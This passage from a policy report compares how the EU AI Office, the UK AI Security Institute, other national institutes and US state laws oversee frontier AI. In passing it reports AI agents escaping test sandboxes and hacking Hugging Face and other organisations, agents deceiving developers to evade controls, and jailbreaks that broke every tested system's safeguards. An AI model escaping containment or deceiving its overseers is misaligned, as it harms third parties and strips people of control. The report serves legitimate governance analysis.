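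Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a European think tank, thinks the main remaining gap is institutional. She wants the DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared way of comparing risks (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The founding decision had called for enforcement under the two laws to be "fully coordinated". Böswald was still recommending this in the autumn of 2026, so the teams had probably not been learning much from each other.

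### The powers in force since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. If officials suspect that a model is dangerously good at cyberattacks, they can demand the company's documents and then access to the model by a set deadline. They can test it themselves or appoint independent experts, and can order the company to reduce the risk. In an emergency, they can keep the model off the EU market before opening a formal case, provided there is initial evidence that the company has broken the law. To impose a fine, they must first send the company their preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. For models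 on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

A package of amendments postponed the law's original core, the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product. The Commission's powers over frontier models, though added to the law late, therefore started 16 months before the main rules on everyday harms are due to apply. If practice on everyday harms prepares a regulator for severe ones, the EU will get most of that practice after its powers over frontier models have begun.

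However, the Act's bans already apply, and since 2 December they have covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Commission's proposal for the amendments would also have the AI Office supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. This may give the office a substantial caseload of present harms, but two years after it began preparing for systemic risks.

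### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions. In October, Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

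OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and Anthropic then reported that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A body without powers could only have relied on the documents it was given or complained publicly.

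The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December, but it may still do so. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could open cases in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

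Any case would have to address the Act's research exemption. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers that stage. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

The exemption makes sense in a product-safety law. A prototype heater on a laboratory bench can't burn down a customer's house, so the law can reasonably apply only once the manufacturer sells it. But an AI agent with a route to the internet can damage other people's systems while its developer is still testing it, as happened to Hugging Face. A law written from the start for loss of control would probably have covered systems still in the laboratory. The legislators got their frontier rules sooner by adding them to an existing bill, but they also kept that bill's assumptions about when a product becomes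 dangerous.

### A strong law and a small team

The AI Office can order a company to hand over a model, while the British institute depends on companies' goodwill. But the AI Office has far fewer people to examine models than the British institute, which has over a hundred technical experts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people a few days before the new powers took effect.

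Virkkunen had said that the AI Safety unit had over 40 people, and at the end of July the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Adding all of them to the safety unit would have nearly doubled its size. But the New York Times still counted about 40 people there in late September, so the new staff had either gone to other units or not yet arrived.

Critics think this is far too few. The New York Times found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech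 site expects enforcement to mostly follow complaints because there are so few officials.

The Commission replies that the office doesn't work alone. Virkkunen pointed to the safety staff's technical backgrounds and to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model. In June the Commission also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. He was one of the two writers who argued in 2019 that present AI policies could affect long-term outcomes. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on recent losses of control and on AI systems that help build their successors.

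The panel gives the Commission good advice, but it can't replace a laboratory. Most of its members have academic jobs and serve two-year terms. The Commission can also hire outside evaluators, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may exclude some of the best people because the field is so small.

The concentration on cybersecurity is another limit. It suits the incidents of 2026 well but helps much less with a model that might guide someone through growing a virus, and the EU can't easily fill that gap from its platform team or its AI policy staff.

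In its first four months, the office has been more active than the prediction drawn from Stinchcombe's work, which was that a harm regulator with frontier duties would wait for complaints. It questioned the leading providers within weeks of getting its powers. But it began with documents, which are what regulators know best. By the Commission's own account, it has so far only asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions, though it has had the right to demand the models themselves since August.

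## Other countries and US states: research centres, existing agencies and one financial regulator

Few other governments have given a frontier-risk body the power to demand a model. Most countries that followed Britain set up a small technical institute attached to a ministry or research organisation. American states have instead given frontier duties to existing agencies. New York chose the agency that supervises its banks and insurers. This is the clearest case of a harm regulator's role being extended to frontier risk, because the agency had already regulated harm for years.

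### The first wave

By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something similar. Araujo and colleagues put three of them, the British, American and Japanese institutes, in a "first wave". All three were part of government, focused on the safety of advanced models, relied mainly on technical staff and had little bureaucracy. None had regulatory powers or overall responsibility for AI.

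The EU AI Office opened at about the same time and did some of the same work, but Araujo and colleagues set it apart because it regulates the whole European AI market. It was the only one of the seven whose work fed directly into a regulatory process. Araujo and colleagues didn't think most countries should copy it because, in their view, an institute without legal powers avoids political fights and heavy procedure and can stay focused on technical work.

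They were less sure about the other three. Canada and Singapore looked similar to the first wave, but there was too little information to tell. France put more weight on innovation, so they thought it might start a second wave.

The classification is useful, but it is weak evidence about origins. Having no regulatory powers is part of the definition of the first wave, so the group can't show that frontier-risk bodies tend to lack them. The institutes are also not independent cases. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process leading up to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all three institutes. If six more governments then set up technical bodies outside their regulators, they may have been copying Britain, so we can't assume that each considered its regulators and rejected them.

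### Seven national institutes

Japan founded its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy ministry. Its staff survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods and help create standards, but Japan announced that they would not do research and development of their own. They have also matched Japan's AI guidelines for business to NIST's Risk Management Framework, which deals mostly with everyday harms. The institute has no legal powers.

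South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The safety institute's researchers study and evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Under the country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, the science ministry, rather than the safety institute, can investigate and fine companies.

Canada announced an institute in April 2024 and founded it that November, within the federal department for industry. According to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, it has C$50 million over five years and works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds academic science. It is meant to study the risks of advanced AI and find ways to reduce them, but it can't compel companies to do anything.

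Australia's government announced an institute later, in November 2025, also within the industry department, to test advanced AI and advise ministers and regulators. Existing regulators remain responsible for enforcement. The institute is therefore meant to help harm regulators from the start, which would be reverse transfer if it works.

India announced its institute in January 2025 under the electronics and IT ministry. The institute divides its work among universities and other research bodies and has no legal powers. Its stated purpose is safety research suited to Indian languages and conditions, including work on bias and faked media, so its mandate is closer to everyday harms than that of most other institutes.

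Singapore is the only one of the seven that turned an existing organisation into its institute. The Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, began in 2022 with about $37 million. Its researchers worked on technology that makes digital services more trustworthy, such as ways to analyse personal data without exposing it. In May 2024 the government designated the centre Singapore's AI safety institute but gave it no power over companies.

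This is close to inheritance, except that the centre had never regulated anyone. It had worked on preventing an everyday harm, the loss of privacy. A researcher who knows how to extract personal data from a trained model already has some of the skills needed to test whether dangerous chemical information can be extracted from one. If the centre's researchers have used their skills in this way, Singapore's case is evidence for the moderate version of the transfer claim. But Araujo and colleagues could not tell in 2024 whether the centre had become a body like the British one. The centre has since led joint tests with other institutes of how well models' safeguards work in different languages, which is relevant to both ordinary misuse and catastrophe.

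France built a network from existing bodies. In 2024 two of them, the computer science institute Inria and the national metrology laboratory LNE, ran an AI evaluation centre. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations, lists the evaluation centre's tasks as developing new tests, providing the equipment for them and organising a regular evaluation campaign. On 31 January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris, the government created the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). It is not a separate legal entity and has no powers of its own. The prime minister's defence secretariat and the economy ministry steer it, and its members are Inria, LNE, the national cybersecurity agency and PEReN, a team of data scientists.

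PEReN is the most interesting INESIA member for the transfer claim. Since 2020 its staff have helped French regulators examine the algorithms of online platforms, so they have experience with systems that were already affecting people. France therefore included people who know everyday AI harms in its frontier-risk body, much as the European Commission told the AI Office to work with the Commission's own algorithm researchers. There is no sign yet that anyone has used either group's methods on a frontier model. INESIA's other members could probably do much of the testing without PEReN, since between them they know computer science, measurement and computer security.

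None of the seven hosts is mainly a harm regulator. Canada and Australia housed their institutes in industry departments, and India chose its IT ministry. France's network answers to a defence secretariat and the economy ministry. Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose technical or research organisations. These governments wanted to understand the models, and probably also wanted to join Britain and the United States in expert discussions about them.

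### The international network

That seat came with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the founding mission statement, in which they described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The statement also covered "government mandated offices", so a country could join without an institute. Australia joined a year before it announced its own institute.

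In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network now aims to agree on ways to measure what advanced AI can do. The announcement also presented public trust as a way to increase the use of AI and thereby create jobs. The ten members stayed the same, and Britain became the coordinator.

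The group's name seems to have changed more than its work, since testing models was already its main activity. The narrower purpose may have kept the group together, because governments that disagree about catastrophic risk can still agree on how to test models.

The network's later work suggests that new institutes get their methods from Britain's AI Security Institute. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it showed that an Anthropic model could exploit security weaknesses. She planned to publish best practice on evaluation at the network's July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The network released such a document when it met in Seoul, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in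 AI measurement*. A country that starts an institute now can use the British institute's tests, so it has little reason to ask its consumer or privacy regulator for them.

### Three state laws

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, although the federal government has opposed such laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes that opposition to fear that too much regulation would slow AI development.

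California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way. They define it as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping with a weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control.

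In California, developers usually have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. In New York, they have 72 hours to report them to an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS).

New York nearly made the same choice as California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes provisions that would have required developers to make their full safety protocols available to the state's homeland security and emergency division and the attorney general. Developers would also have had to pay for a yearly independent audit and send the division a summary. The final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, puts the financial regulator's office in charge and requires developers only to describe how they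 use outside assessors.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Private auditors will therefore do much of the work of checking whether companies follow their own safety rules, and may gain more expertise from it than the state does.

Two states assigned nearly the same reports to different kinds of agency, one to an emergency agency and the other to a financial regulator, which suggests that neither choice depended on knowledge of frontier models. Emergency planners understand disasters but don't usually supervise companies. Financial regulators do, but the disasters they know best are bank failures. A report that a model had helped someone make a nerve agent would be unfamiliar to both.

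### Is New York's office part of the financial regulator?

The DFS is a harm regulator. New York created it in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments. Insurance Business' *New York State Department of Financial Services* reports that the department has more than 1,350 employees, regulates over 3,000 firms and recovered $53 million for consumers in 2024.

There has been some doubt about whether the new office belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS). New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final act, places the office "within the Department of Financial Services", reporting to its superintendent. But in February 2026 the acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, told legislators about a planned Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" (Asrow 2026, in *Joint Legislative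 Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*).

The team that carries out the RAISE Act works inside DIGIT, which is closely tied to the DFS. The DFS advertised a job on the team in August, and the successful applicant will brief the superintendent. In November the DFS announced that "its" office had opened the registration portal for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Asrow may have meant only that DIGIT would be separate from the banking and insurance divisions. For the RAISE Act, at least, the office is clearly part of the financial regulator in law.

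New York could become a more informative example in a few years if DIGIT's role widens as planned. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes plans for DIGIT to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally. Staff who handle everyday online safety would then work beside staff who read reports about weapons and AI models escaping human control.

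### What the financial regulator brings

*What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reports that state officials said they chose the DFS for its experience with complex, high-risk industries. Some of that experience concerns AI. In 2024 Asrow wrote guidance on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, on customer service and complaints at cryptocurrency firms, and on cybersecurity risks. Under the insurance guidance, insurers should, for example, check whether their pricing software charges some groups unfairly. It is hard to find another agency that worked on present AI harms before it received frontier AI duties.

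The department has also learned a new technology before. Asrow told legislators that it had tripled the size of its virtual currency team while she led that work, and had collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. This gives some support to extending an existing agency's remit. But cryptocurrency firms hold customers' money, as banks do, so the department already knew most of what could go wrong. Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests that learning about frontier models will be harder, because little in banking or insurance is related to virology or to an AI agent that hides what it is doing.

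The department's procedures should carry over more easily. Banks and insurers already have to report serious cyberattacks to the DFS within 72 hours, so the department knows how to receive urgent reports and keep them confidential. It also already charges the finance industry for the cost of supervising it, and the RAISE Act makes large developers pay for the new office in the same way. That could give the office steadier funding than CAISSI has. The department developed these strengths by supervising finance, not through its work on AI.

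Although New York gave the duties to an existing agency, it had to write a new law for frontier models. Alston & Bird, a law firm, points out that the act gives the DFS authority over large AI developers that have nothing to do with financial services. Existing banking and insurance law would not have covered these developers.

### Documents, not models

Under the act, the office mostly collects information. Large developers must register, publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office can write further rules on reporting, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information. A year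 of such fines would total less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones.

The reports on internal use are a strength of New York's act. Keshav Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the agents behind the Hugging Face hack were mostly running on an unreleased OpenAI research model. New York's legislators wrote their act for frontier models and explicitly covered internal use, whereas European officials have to argue about whether their product-safety law covers models still in the laboratory.

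The definition of a critical safety incident is weaker. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anybody would not meet that condition. The incident might still count if the agent had deceived its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but the company could dispute that for much longer than the 72 hours allowed for reporting. Companies might therefore not report to New York some of the incidents that would be most useful as warnings.

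These reporting duties do not allow the office's staff to examine a model themselves. They will have to judge a company's account of its own tests, which requires knowing what a good test looks like.

### The staff so far

Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the act takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches compliance at Fordham University (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He leads the RAISE team as deputy director. He came from a company rather than from the department's own staff.

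The job advertised in August gives a better idea of the team's expected work. New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) calls for ten years of relevant experience, including three in roles involving technology, and demonstrated knowledge of AI systems. The duties include reviewing companies' filings, managing staff and contractors, and preparing the annual reports, but not testing models. The office's first known posts suit a body that reviews documents, though an assistant director for operations needn't be a scientist and the office may hire scientists later.

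The attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Its incoming leader, Cristy Phillips, had been a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, so in this case a state did move someone from ordinary legal enforcement to frontier work. She is skilled at building a case against a company, which will matter if a developer lies in its reports. EconoTimes reported that hiring for the rest of the unit was under way.

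On 10 November, Hochul launched a separate body to test advanced AI systems independently, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) reports that it will bring together more than 80 university researchers from across the state, under two interim directors from Cornell Tech and Columbia University. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million research project. The release does not present the centre as growing out of the DFS.

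Even New York, the best case of extending an existing agency, gave the legal duties to a harm regulator and looked to universities for people who could test a model. The European Commission also had to look outside for much of its technical expertise. Staff at New York's office may still learn from reading reports that few other officials see, and the researchers at Binghamton could help explain them. But the compulsory reports have not started, and the state could lose its powers, because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

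### The bodies compared

This table groups the bodies by the kind of organisation they belong to. "None" means a body has no power of its own to compel a company.

| Kind of parent | Body | Parent organisation | Founding purpose | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy ministry | UK AI Security Institute | Science ministry at its founding | Adopting AI safely at first, then testing frontier models | None |
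| Policy ministry | Canada's institute | Industry department | Studying and reducing the risks of advanced AI | None |
| Policy ministry | Australia's institute | Industry department | Testing advanced AI and advising regulators | None |
| Policy ministry | India's institute | Electronics and IT ministry | Safety research suited to India | None |
| Technical or research organisation | CAISSI (United States) | NIST, the measurement agency | Tests for dangerous capabilities | None |
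| Technical or research organisation | Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods and standards | None |
| Technical or research organisation | South Korea's institute | State electronics laboratory | Evaluating and studying AI risks | None |
| Technical or research organisation | Singapore's institute | Nanyang Technological University | Research on digital trust; AI safety added in 2024 | None |
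| Technical or research organisation | New York's research centre | Binghamton University | Independent testing and research | None |
| Network of existing bodies | INESIA (France) | Defence secretariat and economy ministry | Coordinating evaluation and security research | None |
| Harm regulator | EU AI Office | DG CNECT | Enforcing the AI Act | The Commission can demand models, restrict them and fine companies |
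| Harm regulator | New York's RAISE office | Department of Financial Services | Carrying out a law on catastrophic risk | Compulsory reports, rule-making and small fines; the attorney general sues |
| Emergency agency | California's Office of Emergency Services | State government | Disaster response; AI incident reports added in 2026 | Compulsory reports; the attorney general sues |

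## What has passed between harm regulators and frontier-risk bodies

Public bodies with separate origins can still exchange staff, tests and information. Britain offers the best evidence of this because its institute has worked alongside long-established regulators since 2023, and ministers have had to answer questions in Parliament about both.

Many of the reported exchanges are only plans or conversations. If a researcher at the institute tells a regulator what a new model can do, that information may be out of date within months. The regulator gains lasting capacity only if it learns to do something new, such as testing models itself.

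### Expertise

No documented case exists of anyone moving from a British harm regulator to the AI Security Institute, although the institute has over a hundred technical experts and may well have hired one or two that way. The nearest American examples are Elham Tabassi, who came from a measurement agency, and the New York lawyer who moved from ordinary enforcement to an AI unit that will bring court cases but not test models.

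The institute has recruited from national security instead. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the institute's new leaders had experience of national security assessments. He also thought that dropping "safety" from its name had affected the kinds of people it could attract. His evidence appears in the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

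In the other direction, the best evidence concerns Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked Narayan how the government manages risks while companies are still designing their AI systems. He replied that the institute "co-ordinates and often speaks to" people at Ofcom, as he did himself. He said this was to help Ofcom use its powers "upstream", before a product reaches the public, as well as afterwards.

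This is documented co-operation, but Narayan didn't name a decision that Ofcom made differently because of it. He was also defending the government's approach against the suggestion that nobody manages risk early enough, so he had a reason to make the contact sound useful. An account from Ofcom of what it learned would be much better evidence.

Narayan also told the committee that Ofcom was hiring many more machine learning engineers than before, but he gave no figures and did not say where they had worked previously. If these engineers stay, Ofcom will have gained lasting capacity, though by recruiting on the job market, as the institute did. If Cohen and Levinthal's argument holds for public bodies, Ofcom should learn more from talking to the institute with its own engineers than it would if it were staffed mainly by lawyers.

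Other regulators may have less interest in such conversations. Narayan paraphrased the privacy regulator's position as "I regulate privacy as a harm vector, but I do not regulate specific technologies". This approach gives the regulator's staff no particular reason to learn how frontier models work, though it is sensible for privacy regulation, since leaked medical records harm people whatever software leaked them.

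### Methods

Jailbreaking, which means finding prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, is the method with the most obvious use on both sides. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and joined the session as a guest, reminded Narayan that the institute's testers had broken through the safeguards of every system they tried, according to its report of December 2025. The institute runs these tests mainly to find out whether an attacker could get help with a weapon. But a prompt that gets a chatbot to discuss nerve agents may also get it to encourage a teenager to harm herself, which is a matter for Ofcom. Narayan did not say that Ofcom had adopted any of the institute's jailbreaking tests, so this is only a plausible case of reverse transfer.

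The institute has also studied some everyday harms directly. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published experiments in which researchers from the institute and several universities had chatbots discuss politics with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The training and instructions that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A regulator that deals with misleading content could use this finding without repeating the experiment, which it probably could not afford.

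The institute shares a team with the Home Office to study fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes, but the team's results are harder to trace. In his February evidence, Narayan credited the institute with building understanding that ministers could act on across government, "not least" on child safety. He told the committee separately that developers would face a distinct criminal liability over models that can create child sexual abuse material. He didn't say whether the institute's research had led to that decision.

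Methods have moved more clearly towards frontier risk, but they have come from cybersecurity agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on protecting their computers and is not a regulator. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the centre had recommended sandboxing (running a program in a closed environment so that it can't reach other systems), human oversight and tight access controls for AI agents. Security specialists have long taken these precautions with software they don't trust.

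Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, a law firm's bulletin, describes similar guidance that several governments had issued by May. According to the guidance, organisations already manage many of the risks that agents involve, for example by deciding who may access what, but agents also bring new ones. An agent can interpret an instruction in a way nobody expected, and it acts so fast that people may struggle to work out what went wrong.

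In the United States, NIST, the testing centre's parent agency, has worked with security agencies in much the same way. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, as organisations' plans for cyberattacks usually do.

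This is good evidence that established security methods are useful against loss of control, at least in its milder forms. It is weaker evidence for the transfer claim, because security agencies developed these methods against hackers and malicious software, before anyone had to regulate AI. The methods are also not enough on their own, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face began in a test environment meant to contain them.

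### Access and the Mythos results

The institute can often examine models that regulators cannot see. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, according to Narayan's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and had got developers to change some of them before release.

Regulators generally get involved later than the institute. When Chakrabarti asked which of them could block an AI system because of risks in its design, Narayan first mentioned the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions about people. In most other areas, he said, once a company has released a product, regulators check whether it has obeyed the law. The institute sees models early but can't stop a release. Regulators can punish companies, but usually only once people are using the model. Narayan presented this as a reasonable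 combination.

For the combination to work, the institute would have to tell the regulators what it found. A developer that shares an unreleased model voluntarily might share less if the results could be used in an enforcement case against it. The government has not explained how it handles this problem. The institute may pass on only general findings, which would protect its access but leave a regulator without evidence about any particular product.

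Even the institute's own access to models has been in doubt. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned before the 2024 election about reports that some companies had not let the institute test unreleased models. The MPs asked the government to name any company that had refused. In February 2026 Narayan said that the institute's access was the best in the world and that he saw no reason to write it into law. Seven months later the White House interrupted that access for 17 days.

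The best-documented use of the institute's results outside frontier policy came in April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The institute tested Mythos and found it substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had previously assessed. The technology secretary and the security minister reported this result to business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They added that, by the institute's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. A capability growing at the new rate would increase eightfold in a year, rather than nearly tripling.

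The ministers then told businesses to do what the NCSC had been recommending for years: discuss cyber risk at board level, keep software up to date, make backups, use proper passwords and sign up for the centre's free warnings of possible attacks. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the steps for AI-driven threats were "the same cyber hygiene measures" as for traditional ones.

The institute's finding quickly reached organisations concerned with everyday cybercrime, through a letter that appeared about a week after Anthropic's announcement. It made familiar advice more urgent but did not change that advice or explain how to test a model. The letter is a modest documented case of reverse transfer, because capacity built for severe risks produced information that ordinary defenders could use. It would be a stronger case if a harm regulator had used the information. The ministers said that regulators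 would also issue advice in the sectors they supervise, but this was a statement of intent.

Banks are an obvious place to look for the result, since criminals have good reasons to attack them. The Bank of England's published correspondence with ministers, however, predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, so it is not evidence of a response. *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) was published on 1 April and answers a January letter about AI-driven innovation.

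Clearer evidence of general concern among financial authorities appears later in the year. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), an insights paper that sets no policy, says that frontier models put pressure on firms to fix weaknesses faster. It also cites recent work by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that brings financial authorities together, on how frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

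The Dubai paper also helps explain why test results may not be very useful to a bank supervisor as they stand. An evaluator measures what a model can do, while a financial regulator, according to the Dubai Financial Services Authority, mainly needs to know whether those abilities could seriously affect critical financial services. Two banks can face the same model, and one may lose its payment system for a week while the other is unaffected because it had already repaired the flaw the model exploited. Judging such effects from test results therefore requires someone who understands the banks.

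There is no clear public example of a British financial regulator using the institute's Mythos tests to change how it supervises a bank. This may have happened privately, because supervisors keep most of their dealings with banks confidential. The US Treasury's role in examining frontier models came from Trump's June order, not from the American testing centre's results.

Government computer specialists have gone further by using the models themselves. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that frontier AI found over 400 flaws in public sector software during a series of internal events run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had separately helped to cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Both improvements will last if the government keeps up the work, but neither obviously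 depended on the institute's methods. A public body can buy a frontier model and use it to find flaws in its own software without knowing how to test whether the model is dangerous.

### Legal powers and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the most important recent attempt to use existing regulation against frontier risk. It updates British rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services, such as hospitals and energy supplies. ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* explains that twelve regulators enforce these rules, each in its own sector.

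Under the Bill, a regulated organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. It would send both to its regulator and to the NCSC, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duty would also cover serious security breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. Digital service providers would report to the Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator.

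The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not originally treat AI as a separate danger. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed that incident reports should state whether a machine learning system had failed in a way not seen before in that sector. His wording, given in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), also covered failures whose effects someone had prevented. MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported that other senior lawmakers had warned that the Bill did not deal with AI effectively. In August the Lords were still trying to establish whether the Bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots, through amendments listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

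The government took up a version of Spencer's idea on 12 October, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. It promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to consider, through the Bill and the wider regime, how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It would also "explore" better protection for essential services against loss of control. In February, by contrast, Narayan had welcomed an international shift away from abstract, long-term risks and towards the harms that people were already experiencing.

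Most of the October announcement described plans. The Cabinet Office said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. The NCSC and the institute had already begun working together on how to respond to incidents involving agents. But officials acknowledged that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are set up to handle, and that dealing with it would take "new expertise and capabilities". The need for new expertise counts against the strong version of the transfer claim, because Britain has had a national centre for handling cyber incidents since 2016.

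A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Bill, to be followed by secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models. Ministers could penalise companies that refused.

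The Bill could apply indirectly to a frontier model built in California. A regulator already supervises electricity companies, and the Bill would also cover "critical suppliers" to essential services. On Smith's reading, if an electricity company used a frontier model to help run its network, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The clause would then give the British state a legal basis for demanding to test the model, which the institute has never had. Written evidence on the Bill, which UK Parliament published before this amendment, included the complaint that critical suppliers could be designated without having to meet any basic duties.

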